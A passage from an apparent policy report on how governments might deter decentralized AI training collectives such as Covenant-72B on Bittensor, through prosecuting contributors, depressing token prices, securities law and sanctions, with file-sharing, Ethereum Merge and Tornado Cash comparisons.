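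The other big difference is that a training collective has far fewer members than file sharing had users. The record industry filed 5,460 suits in 2004, an average of 455 a month, against a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of people sharing files. At that rate, suits could reach every member of a collective of a few hundred people within a month. Contributors would also judge their risk more accurately, because they would hear about each case in the project's chat channel.

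The record industry had an easier task than a government would have. Copying music without permission was already illegal, so the industry needed no new law, and its customers could switch to legal stores once those opened. A government could offer contributors a similar alternative by licensing some collective runs. A hobbyist who mostly wants to take part might be happy to switch, but a licensed run would be a poor substitute for someone who objects to needing a license.

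### When a run rests on a few peers

Large collective runs depend on few contributors, so a state might not have to deter many people. In an average round of Covenant-72B, about 17 peers contributed to the model. Deterring nine of them would have cut the run's speed by more than half if nobody had taken their places.

A small share of file sharing's millions of users also did most of the uploading. InformationWeek's *100 P2P Users Produce 75% Of Files Downloaded* reports a study of 55,000 files on the two main BitTorrent sites, in which about 100 users had uploaded 66 percent of the content, which accounted for three-quarters of the downloads. However, one of the two groups behind most of the uploads was what the researchers called fake publishers, who post files that are not what they seem, so prosecuting the busiest accounts would have removed many decoys.

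The main problem with this argument is that new contributors can replace those who are punished. At least 70 identities contributed to Covenant-72B over about 81 days, with roughly 24 active at a time, so at least 46 arrived after the start. That is about 17 a month, far more than the two or three a month whom prosecutors would need to penalize. Lidin and colleagues attribute these arrivals to the reward system, which encourages new participants to join quickly when others leave.

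Paying peers makes replacing those who quit partly automatic. If the run's peers divide a fixed monthly sum and a quarter of them quit, each remaining peer earns a third more. The renter's income rises from \$27,648 to \$36,864 while the rental bill stays the same, so the profit triples to \$13,824. The chance of a \$50,000 penalty would then have to reach almost 28 percent a month to drive the renter out. This assumes that the tokens keep their value, which they might not once prosecutions began.

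Those newcomers, however, joined a run that nobody was prosecuting. The threat of prosecution would discourage people from joining as well as from staying, and people who have not invested in the project would probably be easier to deter. The threat would work best against peers that rent chips by the month and can leave without a loss.

A state can't enforce a penalty in a country that won't help collect it. If half of Covenant-72B's peers had been in such countries, scaring off the other half would have doubled the pay of those who remained. EFF noted a similar pattern in file sharing, which grew rapidly outside the United States, where the industry had not been able to sue on the same scale. Bachmann also describes developers who sold their file-sharing programs to obscure offshore companies. For now, American export controls limit how far contributors could shift to such countries, because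 they restrict where B200s may be sold.

Growth might remove the problem of scarce peers. A B200 does roughly the work of a dozen good gaming cards, so about 2,300 cards could replace the 195 chips of a typical Covenant-72B round if the software could use them efficiently. If each card belonged to a different committed hobbyist, a 5.7 percent monthly chance of a penalty would mean about 130 cases a month. The record industry brought cases at more than three times that rate in 2004. But for a network with as many graphics processors as Folding@home had at its peak, the figure would be about 16,000 a month. Punishing contributors is therefore most practical while collectives are small, which is also when their models give a government the least reason to do it.

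### Whether contributors would deserve it

A government could answer the objection that contributors have done nothing unlawful by passing a law first and applying it only to later training runs. The case for such a law could also become stronger if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so, because Kryś and colleagues expect that decentralized training would then do more to spread advanced capabilities.

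Even under a law passed in advance, penalties would be disproportionate, because the fewer people a state catches, the harsher each penalty must be to deter others. If a casual volunteer gains \$20 a month and faces the same one-in-33,000 risk as a file sharer did, the fine has to exceed \$650,000 to outweigh the gain. In the first American file-sharing case to reach a jury, the jury ordered Jammie Thomas, a single mother, to pay \$222,000 for sharing 24 songs. The judge later threw out the verdict over an error in the jury instructions and urged Congress to lower the penalties for people who had made no money.

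Mass enforcement also targets innocent people. The record industry accused a grandmother of using a program that could not run on her Macintosh, and sued a woman who had died months earlier. It withdrew or lost those cases, but many defendants settled because a lawyer would have cost more than the settlement. An innocent volunteer who received a \$3,000 penalty notice would have the same reason to pay.

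Even researchers who never joined a run would have reason to worry. The methods that let strangers train a model together are largely the ones Google develops for its own data centers, and academics helped write the Covenant-72B report. Legislators could address this by exempting publication and regulating only the operation of runs above a certain size. That would protect someone who writes a paper, but not a university unsure whether its pooled run would exceed the size limit.

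The hardest objection to punishing contributors is that nobody can know in advance everything a language model will be able to do or what strangers will use it for. Criminal law generally punishes helpers only if they knew what they were helping with. A peer in the Covenant-72B run had no say in how Covenant AI later trained the model to hold conversations, or in who would download it.

Legislators could avoid this problem by making it an offense to knowingly join an unlicensed run, regardless of what the model turns out to do, much as export law punishes chip smugglers however the chips are used. A contributor could check a public list of licensed runs before joining. This approach is reasonable, but it makes participation a breach of licensing rules, for which a court would probably accept only a modest fine. If the fine were \$5,000, the paid peer in the earlier example would keep contributing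 unless the chance of being caught reached 92 percent a month.

It would be fairer to put the main duty on whoever chooses the model and data and decides who may join. Those people know the most about the run and usually have a company to lose. A true peer-to-peer network might have no such people, leaving only contributors to punish, although they would know even less about what they were helping to build.

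## How far a paid network depends on its token

A government can cut contributors' pay without knowing who they are by driving down the price of the token they earn. How much this harms a training run depends on how contributors turn tokens into money and what else they could do with their machines.

### From new tokens to the electricity bill

Bittensor's chain adds a block every 12 seconds and issues 0.5 TAO with each one, about 3,600 TAO a day, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. The chain pays miners in alpha, their subnet's own token, rather than in TAO. It uses the new TAO to support a market where miners can sell their alpha to cover costs such as electricity.

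1. The chain divides the new TAO among the subnets, mainly by the recent average price of each subnet's alpha.
2. Each subnet has a pool of TAO and alpha, where anyone can exchange one for the other. The chain adds part of the subnet's TAO to the pool's reserves and may spend the rest on buying alpha.
3. The subnet issues up to one new alpha per block to its participants. By default, 18 percent goes to the owner, 41 percent to miners, and 41 percent to validators and the people who stake with them. The miners' scores determine how they divide their part, and the chain normally pays out every 72 minutes.
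4. A miner exchanges the alpha for TAO in the pool.
5. The miner sells the TAO on an exchange and uses the dollars to pay for electricity or rented chips.

In sample figures for Subnet 4, called Targon, the chain spends 0.0297 TAO per block buying the subnet's alpha token, or about 214 TAO a day. Participants earn 7,200 alpha a day, worth about 408 TAO. If they sold all of it, the chain would buy about half. But the chain pays with newly issued TAO, so the dollars still have to come from people who want to own TAO.

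A fall in alpha's price also reduces this support. After working out each subnet's share $s$ of the new TAO, the chain multiplies it by

$$\text{gate} = \frac{1}{1 + (\theta / s)^3}$$

and then rescales the results so that they add up to the whole. The midpoint $\theta$ is normally the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet. A subnet at the midpoint keeps half of its weight. If its share then halved and the midpoint stayed put, it would keep only a ninth of the smaller share, so its weight would fall by 89 percent in all.

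A subnet cut off from new TAO would still pay its miners the same amount of alpha, because the third step doesn't depend on how much TAO the subnet gets, but the miners would find it harder to sell that alpha at a good price. Under the current rules, a suspension like the one Covenant AI alleged in April would affect miners in this way.

The rules change often. An earlier version of Bittensor's *Emissions*, from July 2026, describes a price formula introduced in June, with no gate and a fixed split between owners, miners and validators. Anyone who buys hardware to earn alpha therefore depends on both the token and the developers who set the rules.

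Gensyn and Psyche don't appear to pay a comparable wage. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* lists 2 percent of Gensyn's tokens as rewards for using its test network. According to AAP's *Gensyn Launches \$AI Token Sale on Sonar*, this pool gave test users a bonus on tokens they bought in the public sale, so it was closer to a discount than a wage. Nous Research invited people who wanted to train on Psyche to contact it, but does not seem to have launched a token to pay them.

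### When a peer starts losing money

Targon's figures can be used to estimate when a training peer would run at a loss. Its miners together receive 147.6 alpha every 72 minutes, or 123 an hour, and each alpha is worth 0.0566 TAO. Suppose a training subnet paid the same total to 20 peers in equal shares, and each peer rented eight B200 chips. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, puts the median on-demand price of a B200 at \$7.99 an hour in November 2026, so each peer would pay \$63.92 an hour. It would break even when the price of TAO was

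$$\frac{\$63.92 \times 20}{123 \times 0.0566} \approx \$184$$

If TAO traded at \$250, close to its low in April, each peer would earn about \$87 an hour, of which \$23 would be profit.

GPU rents vary widely, and the break-even price varies with them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists \$3.68 for a B200 in April 2026. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that another index rose from \$2.31 to \$4.95 in six weeks that spring. The indexes measure different parts of the market, so they don't form a single trend.

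| Peer | Cost per hour | Break-even price of TAO |
|---|---|---|
| Rents at \$7.99 per chip | \$63.92 | \$184 |
| Rents at \$4.95 per chip | \$39.60 | \$114 |
| Rents at \$3.68 per chip | \$29.44 | \$85 |
| Rents at \$2.31 per chip | \$18.48 | \$53 |
| Owns the machine and pays only for electricity | \$1.40 | \$4 |

The spring rise in rents alone would have raised the break-even price of TAO from \$53 to \$114. A state would have to cut TAO's price by more than half to put these peers under as much financial pressure as that six-week rise did.

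The last row assumes that the machine draws 14 kilowatts and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner with no other use for the machine would keep running it through almost any fall in the token's price, but most B200 owners can rent their chips to somebody else.

The token's price also affects whether people buy machines. Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B200 Pricing* estimates that an eight-chip system costs \$450,000 to \$550,000. With TAO at \$250, a \$500,000 machine in the example would take about eight months to pay for itself. A buyer therefore has to trust the token for months, while a renter can decide each day whether to continue. A credible threat to the token's future could discourage purchases before it drove away any existing peer, though a buyer could always fall back on the rental market.

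A lower token price would usually shrink a run without ending it, because the chain pays out the same number of tokens however many peers share them. At \$250, miners in the example earn \$1,740 an hour in total, which covers the costs of 27 peers renting at \$7.99 per chip. At \$125 it would cover 13, and at \$50 it would cover five. A run planned for 20 peers would take about one and a half times as long with 13. Five could finish it only if the organizers were willing to wait and five peers' chips were enough to make worthwhile progress.

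The subnet's own token is easier to push down than TAO. Targon's pool holds about 2.4 million alpha and 137,000 TAO. If someone sold a million alpha into it and nobody bought, the price would halve. A million alpha is about a sixth of all the alpha Targon has issued, and would be worth some \$14 million before the sale with TAO at \$250. One large investor could cause this drop by selling in a panic. Templar's token fell by more than half in a single day in April.

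### A lower price, lost exchanges or a ban on holding

A token becomes worth less to contributors when its price falls, when they lose places to sell it, or when holding it is banned, but each of these drives away different people.

A fall in the token's market price cuts everyone's pay by the same proportion, in every country. The peers with the highest costs leave first. The fall also hurts investors and miners on other subnets.

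If exchanges stopped trading TAO, the quoted price might hold up, but peers would struggle to sell at that price. Those who rent their machines would be hit hardest because their bills are in dollars. In the example, a peer that had to sell privately for more than 27 percent below the \$250 market price would lose money. A peer that owned its machine could keep the tokens and wait. Ending exchange trading would also deprive investigators of their best source of names.

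A legal ban on holding the token would affect even peers who never sell. The chain credits miners automatically, so a miner in a country with the ban could break the law just by being paid. Law-abiding peers would leave, and peers abroad would divide their share of the rewards. To act against those who stayed, the government would have to identify them, and avoiding that is the main advantage of attacking the token instead of its users.

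### What GPU owners did when Ethereum stopped paying

Ethereum offers the best evidence of what happens when a network stops paying for computing. Until September 2022, it paid miners who competed to solve puzzles using graphics processors (GPUs), a process that protected the ledger from fraud. On September 15, in a change called the Merge, Ethereum replaced the miners with validators who put up tokens as security, and it stopped paying GPU owners.

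*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) tracks how much of this computing power moved to other coins. Each coin uses a different puzzle, so the researchers compared how fast 12 GPU models solved each one and converted the totals into Ethereum's units. They used the conversion that gave the lowest totals, which makes their results minimums. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022) quotes another observer's running estimate for the period between their first and last measurements.

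| Time after the Merge | Share of Ethereum's former computing power mining other coins | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At the peak, on the day itself | At least 41% | Kiffer and colleagues |
| One month | About 23% | DSHR's Blog |
| Five and a half months | At least 12% | Kiffer and colleagues |

More than half of Ethereum's computing power may have stopped mining at once, and most of the rest stopped within months. Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with a very similar puzzle, received nearly two-thirds of the computing power that moved to other networks, and its total grew sixfold. Some miners joined new copies of Ethereum that kept the old system.

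Others left GPU mining. According to Kiffer and colleagues, two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their GPUs to AI and scientific computing, and both reported heavy losses. DSHR's Blog argues that much of the freed electricity and rack space went to Bitcoin machines.

The other coins could not support all the miners because their rewards did not grow to match the computing power the miners brought. The day after the Merge, the mining company f2pool estimated in its *PoW Round Up* (2022) that these coins could sustain only 20 percent of the GPU computing power. More than a month later, an executive at a mining services company said under 20 percent of that power had found another use, according to CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (2022). Five months after the Merge, a given amount of computing earned about an eighth of what Ethereum had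 paid.

Many miners kept mining at a loss for a while. A month after the Merge, no coin earned enough to cover a GPU's electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 5 cents, only 14 percent of the remaining mining activity was on coins that covered it. About a fifth of Ethereum's former computing power was therefore mining at a loss even at 5 cents. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts in which miners said they continued because they hoped for higher prices, used the heat at home or believed in the coins.

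If Covenant-72B had lost computing power at the same rate, its 24 active peers would have dropped to about three in under six months. But the Merge doesn't show that 12 percent of peers would work for nothing, because the miners who remained were still earning something from other coins. It also doesn't show how many miners would have kept working out of loyalty to Ethereum, because Ethereum no longer had any use for their GPUs.

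B200 owners might leave faster than the miners did. In September 2022, few people wanted to rent a gaming card, whereas data-center chips in 2026 command high rents. On the other hand, many Ethereum miners had already earned back the price of their hardware, so they could stop without losing money on it. A peer still paying off a \$500,000 machine would need to earn something from it, whether from training or from another customer.

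### The December 2025 halving

Bittensor also had a planned cut in token issuance, which took place in December 2025. Moore (2025), in *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*, had expected the daily issue of TAO to drop from about 7,200 to 3,600 as early as December 14.

The halving of TAO reduced the amount the chain put into each subnet's market, but it did not change miners' payments, which are made in alpha. Each subnet's alpha has its own halving schedule, which starts when the subnet launches. Miners' income would have fallen only if alpha then lost value in dollars.

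There seems to be no published count of the miners who left after the halving or after the price fall in April 2026. Researchers could compile one from the chain's public records, but they would be counting registered keys, and a miner can keep a key registered after switching off most of the machines behind it.

Covenant-72B was in training that December, so the halving may have fallen within the run. The run was short of peers midway through, but Lidin and colleagues tracked participation by training step rather than date, so their figures don't show whether the shortage was related to the halving. Some peers may have stayed because they expected a smaller supply of TAO to raise its price.

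### Runs that don't need a token

Attacking a token does not affect a training run whose contributors aren't paid in tokens. The contributors to Pluralis-8B, for instance, were unpaid. A university that lends idle chips to a shared project, or a charity that pays for them with a grant, has no reason to care about the price of TAO.

A company could also pay peers in ordinary money. At \$7.99 per chip-hour, all the chips in the Covenant-72B run would have cost about \$3 million over its 81 days. Nous Research's \$50 million funding round would have covered that cost many times over. However, Digital Money Box's *Nous Research secures \$50M from Paradigm to build decentralized AI on Solana* reports that the round put a "\$1 billion token valuation" on the company, which suggests that its investors expected a token eventually.

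Peers abroad might prefer payment in a stablecoin, a token designed to keep the value of a dollar. This would protect them from a fall in TAO, but the run would then depend on the company that issues the stablecoin and on the exchanges that accept it.

Prime Intellect planned to give contributors a share in the models they helped train. According to the crypto blogger defi-kai, the company intended to record these shares as tokens that would also carry voting rights. Such a share has value only if the model earns money or someone will buy the share, so it suits contributors who own their machines and can wait better than those who must pay rent on them each month. defi-kai also notes that the company's runs had attracted only around 20 participants, and considers it an open question whether paid participation can be sustained.

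Larger training runs are harder to fund without a token. A run the size of GPT-4's would need about 40 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, or roughly \$125 million at the same cost per operation. No collective has yet trained a model on that scale. Few charities would spend that much on a model to give away. Investors might, but they would want to own a company, which a state could pressure directly. Token buyers can supply large sums without anyone owning the model, so a large, open run with no company behind it would be the most exposed to an attack on its token.

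### The price rise of June 2026

Government action can also coincide with a rise in the price of these tokens. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

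By the next afternoon, several tokens linked to decentralized AI had risen. Stocktwits' *Anthropic's Top AI Shutdown Turns Into Bittensor's Biggest Pump In Months* (2026) reports a gain of nearly 16 percent for TAO. The Block's *Venice and Morpheus tokens climb as US ban on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports gains of about 14 percent for the token of Venice, a service that runs open models, and 21 percent for that of Morpheus, a network that rewards people for computing power, code and capital. Supporters of all three projects presented the order as proof that people need AI that no government can turn off.

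The order is well documented, but the evidence that it caused the price rise is weak. That explanation came largely from people promoting the tokens. Less than \$300,000 of Morpheus's token changed hands that day, so a few buyers could have moved its price. Neither report compares the gains with the rest of the cryptocurrency market over the same hours. The Block wrote only that the order "appeared to be" the trigger and left open whether the gains would last.

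The government also relented quickly, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June and lifting the remaining restrictions on June 30 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If fear of such orders drove the rise, the tokens should have lost some of their gain relative to other cryptocurrencies when access returned. Comparing prices around both dates would test this better than looking at one weekend's gains.

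If the order caused the rise, it increased the pay of people training models on Bittensor. In the example with 20 peers, a 16 percent rise in TAO from \$250 would raise each peer's profit by 60 percent, from \$23 to \$37 an hour, as long as the price held and no new peers arrived to share the tokens. A government that restricted the leading companies' models could then unintentionally make the collectives more attractive to join.

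## Securities and sanctions law applied to AI network tokens

A government can use securities or sanctions law to try to stop people from buying a token, even without a law about AI. It can argue under securities law that somebody sold the token as an unregistered investment. It can also put the people or organizations behind the token on a sanctions list and forbid its citizens to deal with them. Either step could lead exchanges to drop the token, which would cut contributors' pay. But the government would have to prove different things in each case, and different people would bear the penalty.

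### When a token is an investment

In the United States, anyone who sells a security must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. Stocks and bonds are securities, and so is an "investment contract", which the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* in 1946. The company sold strips of a Florida orange grove to people who had no wish to farm, along with contracts to tend the trees and share the profits. The Court held that the land and the service contract together were a security, although an orange grove by itself is not.

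Under the Howey test, a deal is an investment contract only if it has four elements: an investment of money, a common enterprise, an expectation of profit, and profit that comes from the efforts of others. Courts often count the last two as one. A token that pays for training reaches people in two ways, and the test gives different results for each.

| Element | A peer that earns the token | An investor who buys it |
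|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Doubtful, since the peer gives work | Yes |
| Common enterprise | Arguable, since peers share one pot but get separate scores | Likely if the buyers' money goes into one project, less clear for purchases from other traders |
| Expectation of profit | Mostly pay for a service | Usually |
| Efforts of others | Mostly the peer's own | Depends on what the seller promised |

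Courts have accepted goods and services, not just cash, as an investment, according to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). But the Supreme Court has refused to treat employees' labor as an investment in their pension plan. In 2023, a federal judge in New York found that employees and developers whom the company Ripple had paid in its token, XRP, had not invested money. A peer that delivers updates and receives tokens is in a similar position.

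The same judge held that anonymous buyers on exchanges had not bought investment contracts either, because they couldn't know whether their money went to Ripple or to another trader. Less than three weeks later, another judge on the same court rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs.

The SEC now says a token comes with an investment contract when the issuer persuades people to buy it by promising "essential managerial efforts", meaning work on which the project's success depends. The promise must come from the issuer or someone acting for it, and must reach the buyer by the time of the sale. The SEC gives much more weight to a detailed plan than to a vague one.

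Suppose the owner of a Bittensor subnet announces a 200-billion-parameter model for next June. The owner names the engineers, publishes a budget, explains that income from the model will go toward buying back the subnet's token, and sells \$4 million of its own tokens. That sale would probably meet all four elements of the Howey test. It probably would not meet them if the owner had only called the token "the future of open AI". TAO is a harder case because Bittensor issued it as a reward for work and held no initial coin offering, although the foundation behind the network has made many promises about the network's future.

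The SEC also considers an investment contract to have ended once the issuer has done what it promised or has plainly and publicly given up. A subnet team that announced its departure, as Covenant AI did in April 2026, could end any investment contract that rested on its promises. The team would still be liable for an earlier unregistered sale or for misleading statements.

These rules pose little risk to peers. A peer's sale of a token would be a securities transaction if the token still came with an investment contract at the time, but the law exempts most sales by people who are not issuers, underwriters or dealers.

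### American policy at the end of 2026

The SEC published this interpretation in March 2026, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, agreed to apply its own law consistently with it. The agencies name 16 tokens as "digital commodities", which are not securities, and mention two more in a footnote. Solana's and Ethereum's tokens are on the list, so the blockchains that Psyche and Gensyn use have some official protection.

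TAO is not on the list, but its absence is weak evidence about its status, because the agencies explain that they chose the 16 because each already had a regulated futures contract. A more serious difficulty for TAO is that the SEC and CFTC describe a digital commodity's network as having no "central party" that oversees participation or distributes rewards, and Bittensor's three key-holders look very much like one. However, the agencies don't seem to apply this condition strictly, since their list includes Hedera's token even though a council of large companies governs that network.

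The ruling also treats mining rewards as payment for services, not investment profits, but only for work that confirms transactions on a public blockchain. It does not cover Bittensor's miners, who train models, although the same reasoning fits their work. The law firm Davis Polk says it is still unclear when a token becomes subject to an investment contract and for how long.

The closest precedent for paying peers is a September 2025 letter from SEC staff about DoubleZero, a network whose members earn a token called 2Z for supplying fast data links. The staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement action over these payments. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Relief for DePIN DoubleZero* describes the applicant as a Cayman Islands foundation without members, a legal form that a training network could copy. Cieplak, Dudek and colleagues (2025) compare the payments with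 mining rewards in *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for DePIN Token Distributions*. But The Block's *SEC grants DePIN project DoubleZero no-action relief over token distribution* (2025) makes clear that such a letter is a statement of enforcement policy that depends on the facts the applicant gave. Another network can't rely on it as a legal ruling.

In August 2026, the SEC proposed rules with two exemptions from registration, one for up to \$5 million over four years and another for up to \$75 million a year (SEC, *Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026). The smaller exemption would cover tokens that people receive for operating, governing or securing a network, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026). In *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*, Steptoe interprets this as including rewards for validators and contributors,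 and notes that an issuer could use the exemption only once for the same token.

A training network could quickly reach the \$5 million exemption limit if rewards counted at their market price. In the earlier example based on the subnet Targon, with TAO at \$250, miners earn about \$42,000 a day, or \$3.4 million over the 81 days of a run like Covenant-72B. That is within the limit, but the total would be \$8.3 million if the shares of the owner, the validators and their backers also counted. Bittensor as a whole issues \$5 million worth of TAO in less than six days. Rewards that aren't part of an investment contract need no exemption, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

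The proposal would also give issuers a formal way out by letting them certify on Form TR that they had completed or permanently stopped the work they promised, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026). A team in the middle of a promised training run could not truthfully certify this.

The SEC's comment period, set in the Federal Register (SEC, 2026), ended on October 20. A day later, the fund manager Bitwise asked for clearer protection for funds that rely on another company's Form TR, according to NewsBTC's *Bitwise Asks SEC To Protect Funds Relying On Token Status Filings* (2026). The March interpretation is in force, but the August rules are still a proposal.

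Congress has not settled the question either. The CLARITY Act would give the crypto industry its first comprehensive federal framework, but on September 15 it suffered what NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) calls a stinging defeat. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that senators voted 49 to 50 on a motion to take up the bill, which was still pending in late October. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Without a statute, a future SEC could withdraw the March interpretation by a vote of its commissioners, and courts don't have to follow it.

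The SEC does not appear to have sued anyone over TAO or granted it an exemption. Investors can already get exposure to TAO through the Grayscale Bittensor Trust, whose shares trade over the counter under the symbol GTAO. On October 23, Grayscale amended its filing to list the shares on NYSE Arca but gave no listing date, according to EconoTimes' *Grayscale Amends Bittensor Trust Filing for Planned NYSE Arca Listing* (2026). The shares cost 22 percent more than the TAO behind them that day, so some investors will pay extra to avoid handling the token themselves. A listing would not determine whether TAO itself is a security, since shares in a gold fund are securities even though gold is not.

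### What securities cases did to two networks

The SEC's case against LBRY shows how much damage a securities lawsuit can do to a company. LBRY built a blockchain for sharing videos and sold tokens to pay for it. The SEC sued in 2021 and won the following year. The judge imposed a penalty of only \$111,614, but LBRY closed in October 2023 because of debts that included its legal bills. The blockchain kept running without the company. In the March 2026 interpretation, the SEC lists LBRY's token as a digital commodity.

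In 2020, a court stopped the messaging company Telegram from delivering the tokens it had sold to raise \$1.7 billion for a blockchain. Telegram agreed to return more than \$1.2 billion to investors, paid a penalty of \$18.5 million and gave up the project. Other developers then finished the network from its public code.

Both cases punished the company but did not stop the technology. A training run depends more on its operator than these blockchains did, so a lawsuit that bankrupted the operator partway through might end the run.

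The operator can easily avoid that, though, by registering its token sales, using an exemption, or raising money from a few wealthy investors instead of selling tokens to the public. The peers would keep training as before, and the SEC would have no further complaint. Securities law can therefore deter people from raising money in certain ways, but it doesn't let a government demand that they stop training.

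Pressure on exchanges is less predictable. In June 2023, the SEC described Solana's and Cardano's tokens as securities in lawsuits against two large exchanges. The trading app Robinhood dropped both tokens within weeks, although no court had ruled on whether they were securities. The SEC now calls both tokens commodities. This threat depends so much on who runs the SEC that it would not worry the organizers of a project they expected to finish in three months.

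### How a sanctions listing works

American sanctions begin with an emergency and end with a compliance officer at an exchange.

1. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. An executive order then describes the conduct that can get someone listed, such as terrorism.
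2. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, decides that a person or organization fits the description and adds it to a public list. This is called a designation. There is no trial, but the target can petition for removal or sue afterward.
3. Americans who hold the target's property must freeze it. The target still owns the property but can't use it. Americans must also stop dealing with the target, and with any company in which listed parties own at least half.
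4. OFAC can fine people who break these rules without knowing it, because civil liability is strict. The maximum is \$377,700 per violation, the figure the Treasury set in January 2025, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Anyone who breaks the rules willfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of \$1 million.
5. Exchanges compare their customers' transactions with the wallet addresses that OFAC publishes. Most would rather refuse a doubtful payment than risk a fine, so a listing also affects people whom nobody has accused of anything.

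After OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a program for hiding payments, a prankster used it to send small sums to celebrities, who could not refuse them. Because sanctions liability is strict, receiving the money was technically a violation, and OFAC had to explain that it would not prioritize such cases.

A foreign exchange can also break American law by causing Americans to deal with people under sanctions. In 2023, Binance, the largest exchange, agreed to pay OFAC \$969 million for matching American customers with traders in Iran and other sanctioned places. OFAC may also sanction a foreign exchange that helps a listed party.

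### Tornado Cash and property that nobody owns

OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than \$7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. According to the law firm Bracewell (2024), OFAC acted under two executive orders, one on malicious cyber activity and the other on North Korea. The listing covered Tornado Cash's smart contracts, which are programs on Ethereum that pool users' money and pay it out again. Six users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

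The plaintiffs lost at first. The district court deferred to OFAC's definition of property and found that Tornado Cash's smart contracts met it, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains. The court also found that the organization behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because their use earned it revenue.

The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. Lawyers who analyzed the ruling, including Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, set out an argument with four main steps.

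First, the judges interpreted the statute for themselves. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the judges held that "property" ordinarily means something a person can own. In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash ran a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody, including the developers, could change or delete the main contracts. The judges concluded that nobody owns such a contract because nobody can exclude others from using it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024).

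OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services, so the judges considered those too. They held that an unchangeable program is not a contract, even if it is called a "smart contract", because there is no other party to agree with. They also held that it is not a service. BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) lists this among the main holdings, and 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024), from a blog about the Fifth Circuit, stresses that OFAC failed even under its own definitions.

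Finally, the judges observed that the sanctions didn't stop North Korean hackers from using the contracts, because no one could shut them out. The judges accepted that this left a gap in a 1977 law, but said that Congress would have to fill it.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025. It described the removal as its own choice after a review and did not concede that the court was right. The following month, the district court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Roman Semenov, one of the developers, stayed on the list as an individual, and criminal cases against developers went ahead separately.

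The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Courts elsewhere could accept the district court's original reasoning, so a government that wanted to test the point would try to have the case heard outside those states.

### Which parts of a training network the Treasury could block

Under *Van Loon*, the Treasury cannot sanction code that nobody can change, but very little of a training network is code of this kind. The table applies only if the Treasury has legal grounds to put someone on the sanctions list.

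| Part | Could the Treasury block it? | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Upgradeable contract | Probably, if a listed party controls it | Pay or scheduling stops if whoever controls it obeys |
| Foundation's treasury | Yes, where an American or an exchange holds it | Money for development runs short |
| Company | Yes, if a foreign party has an interest in it | The run may lose its operator |
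| Validator | Yes, its stake and its income | Another validator takes over |
| Worker's wallet | Yes in law, but in practice mostly at exchanges | One peer loses its pay |
| Unchangeable code | No, under *Van Loon* | None |

Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) presents the difference between contracts that an operator can modify or disconnect and those that nobody can alter as the main lesson for developers. Bittensor's rules are in the first group, since two of three key-holders can change them. They would remain there after the planned move to on-chain governance, because a vote could still change them. A court would then have to decide whether thousands of voters can own a program together.

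A network could make its code permanent to escape sanctions, but then nobody could fix mistakes or update the training system, which would soon become obsolete.

The foundation's treasury is the simplest target for sanctions, because the foundation owns the tokens in it and has to exchange some of them for dollars to pay its staff. Registering in the Cayman Islands would not protect it, since sanctions mainly apply to foreigners. An American company is harder to sanction, because IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest. Courts read "interest" broadly, so a foreign investor might be enough, but a collective whose company, contributors and money were all American would mostly fall under ordinary law.

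Sanctioning a validator would stop it from cashing out and would also affect other validators. After Tornado Cash was sanctioned, many of the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks began leaving out transactions with the listed addresses. By November 2022, nearly 80 percent of new blocks came through services that did this. The transactions still went through, usually after a short wait, because the remaining blocks included them. Bittensor has a short list of approved block validators with ties to one foundation, so a similar reaction there could shut out a sanctioned party completely.

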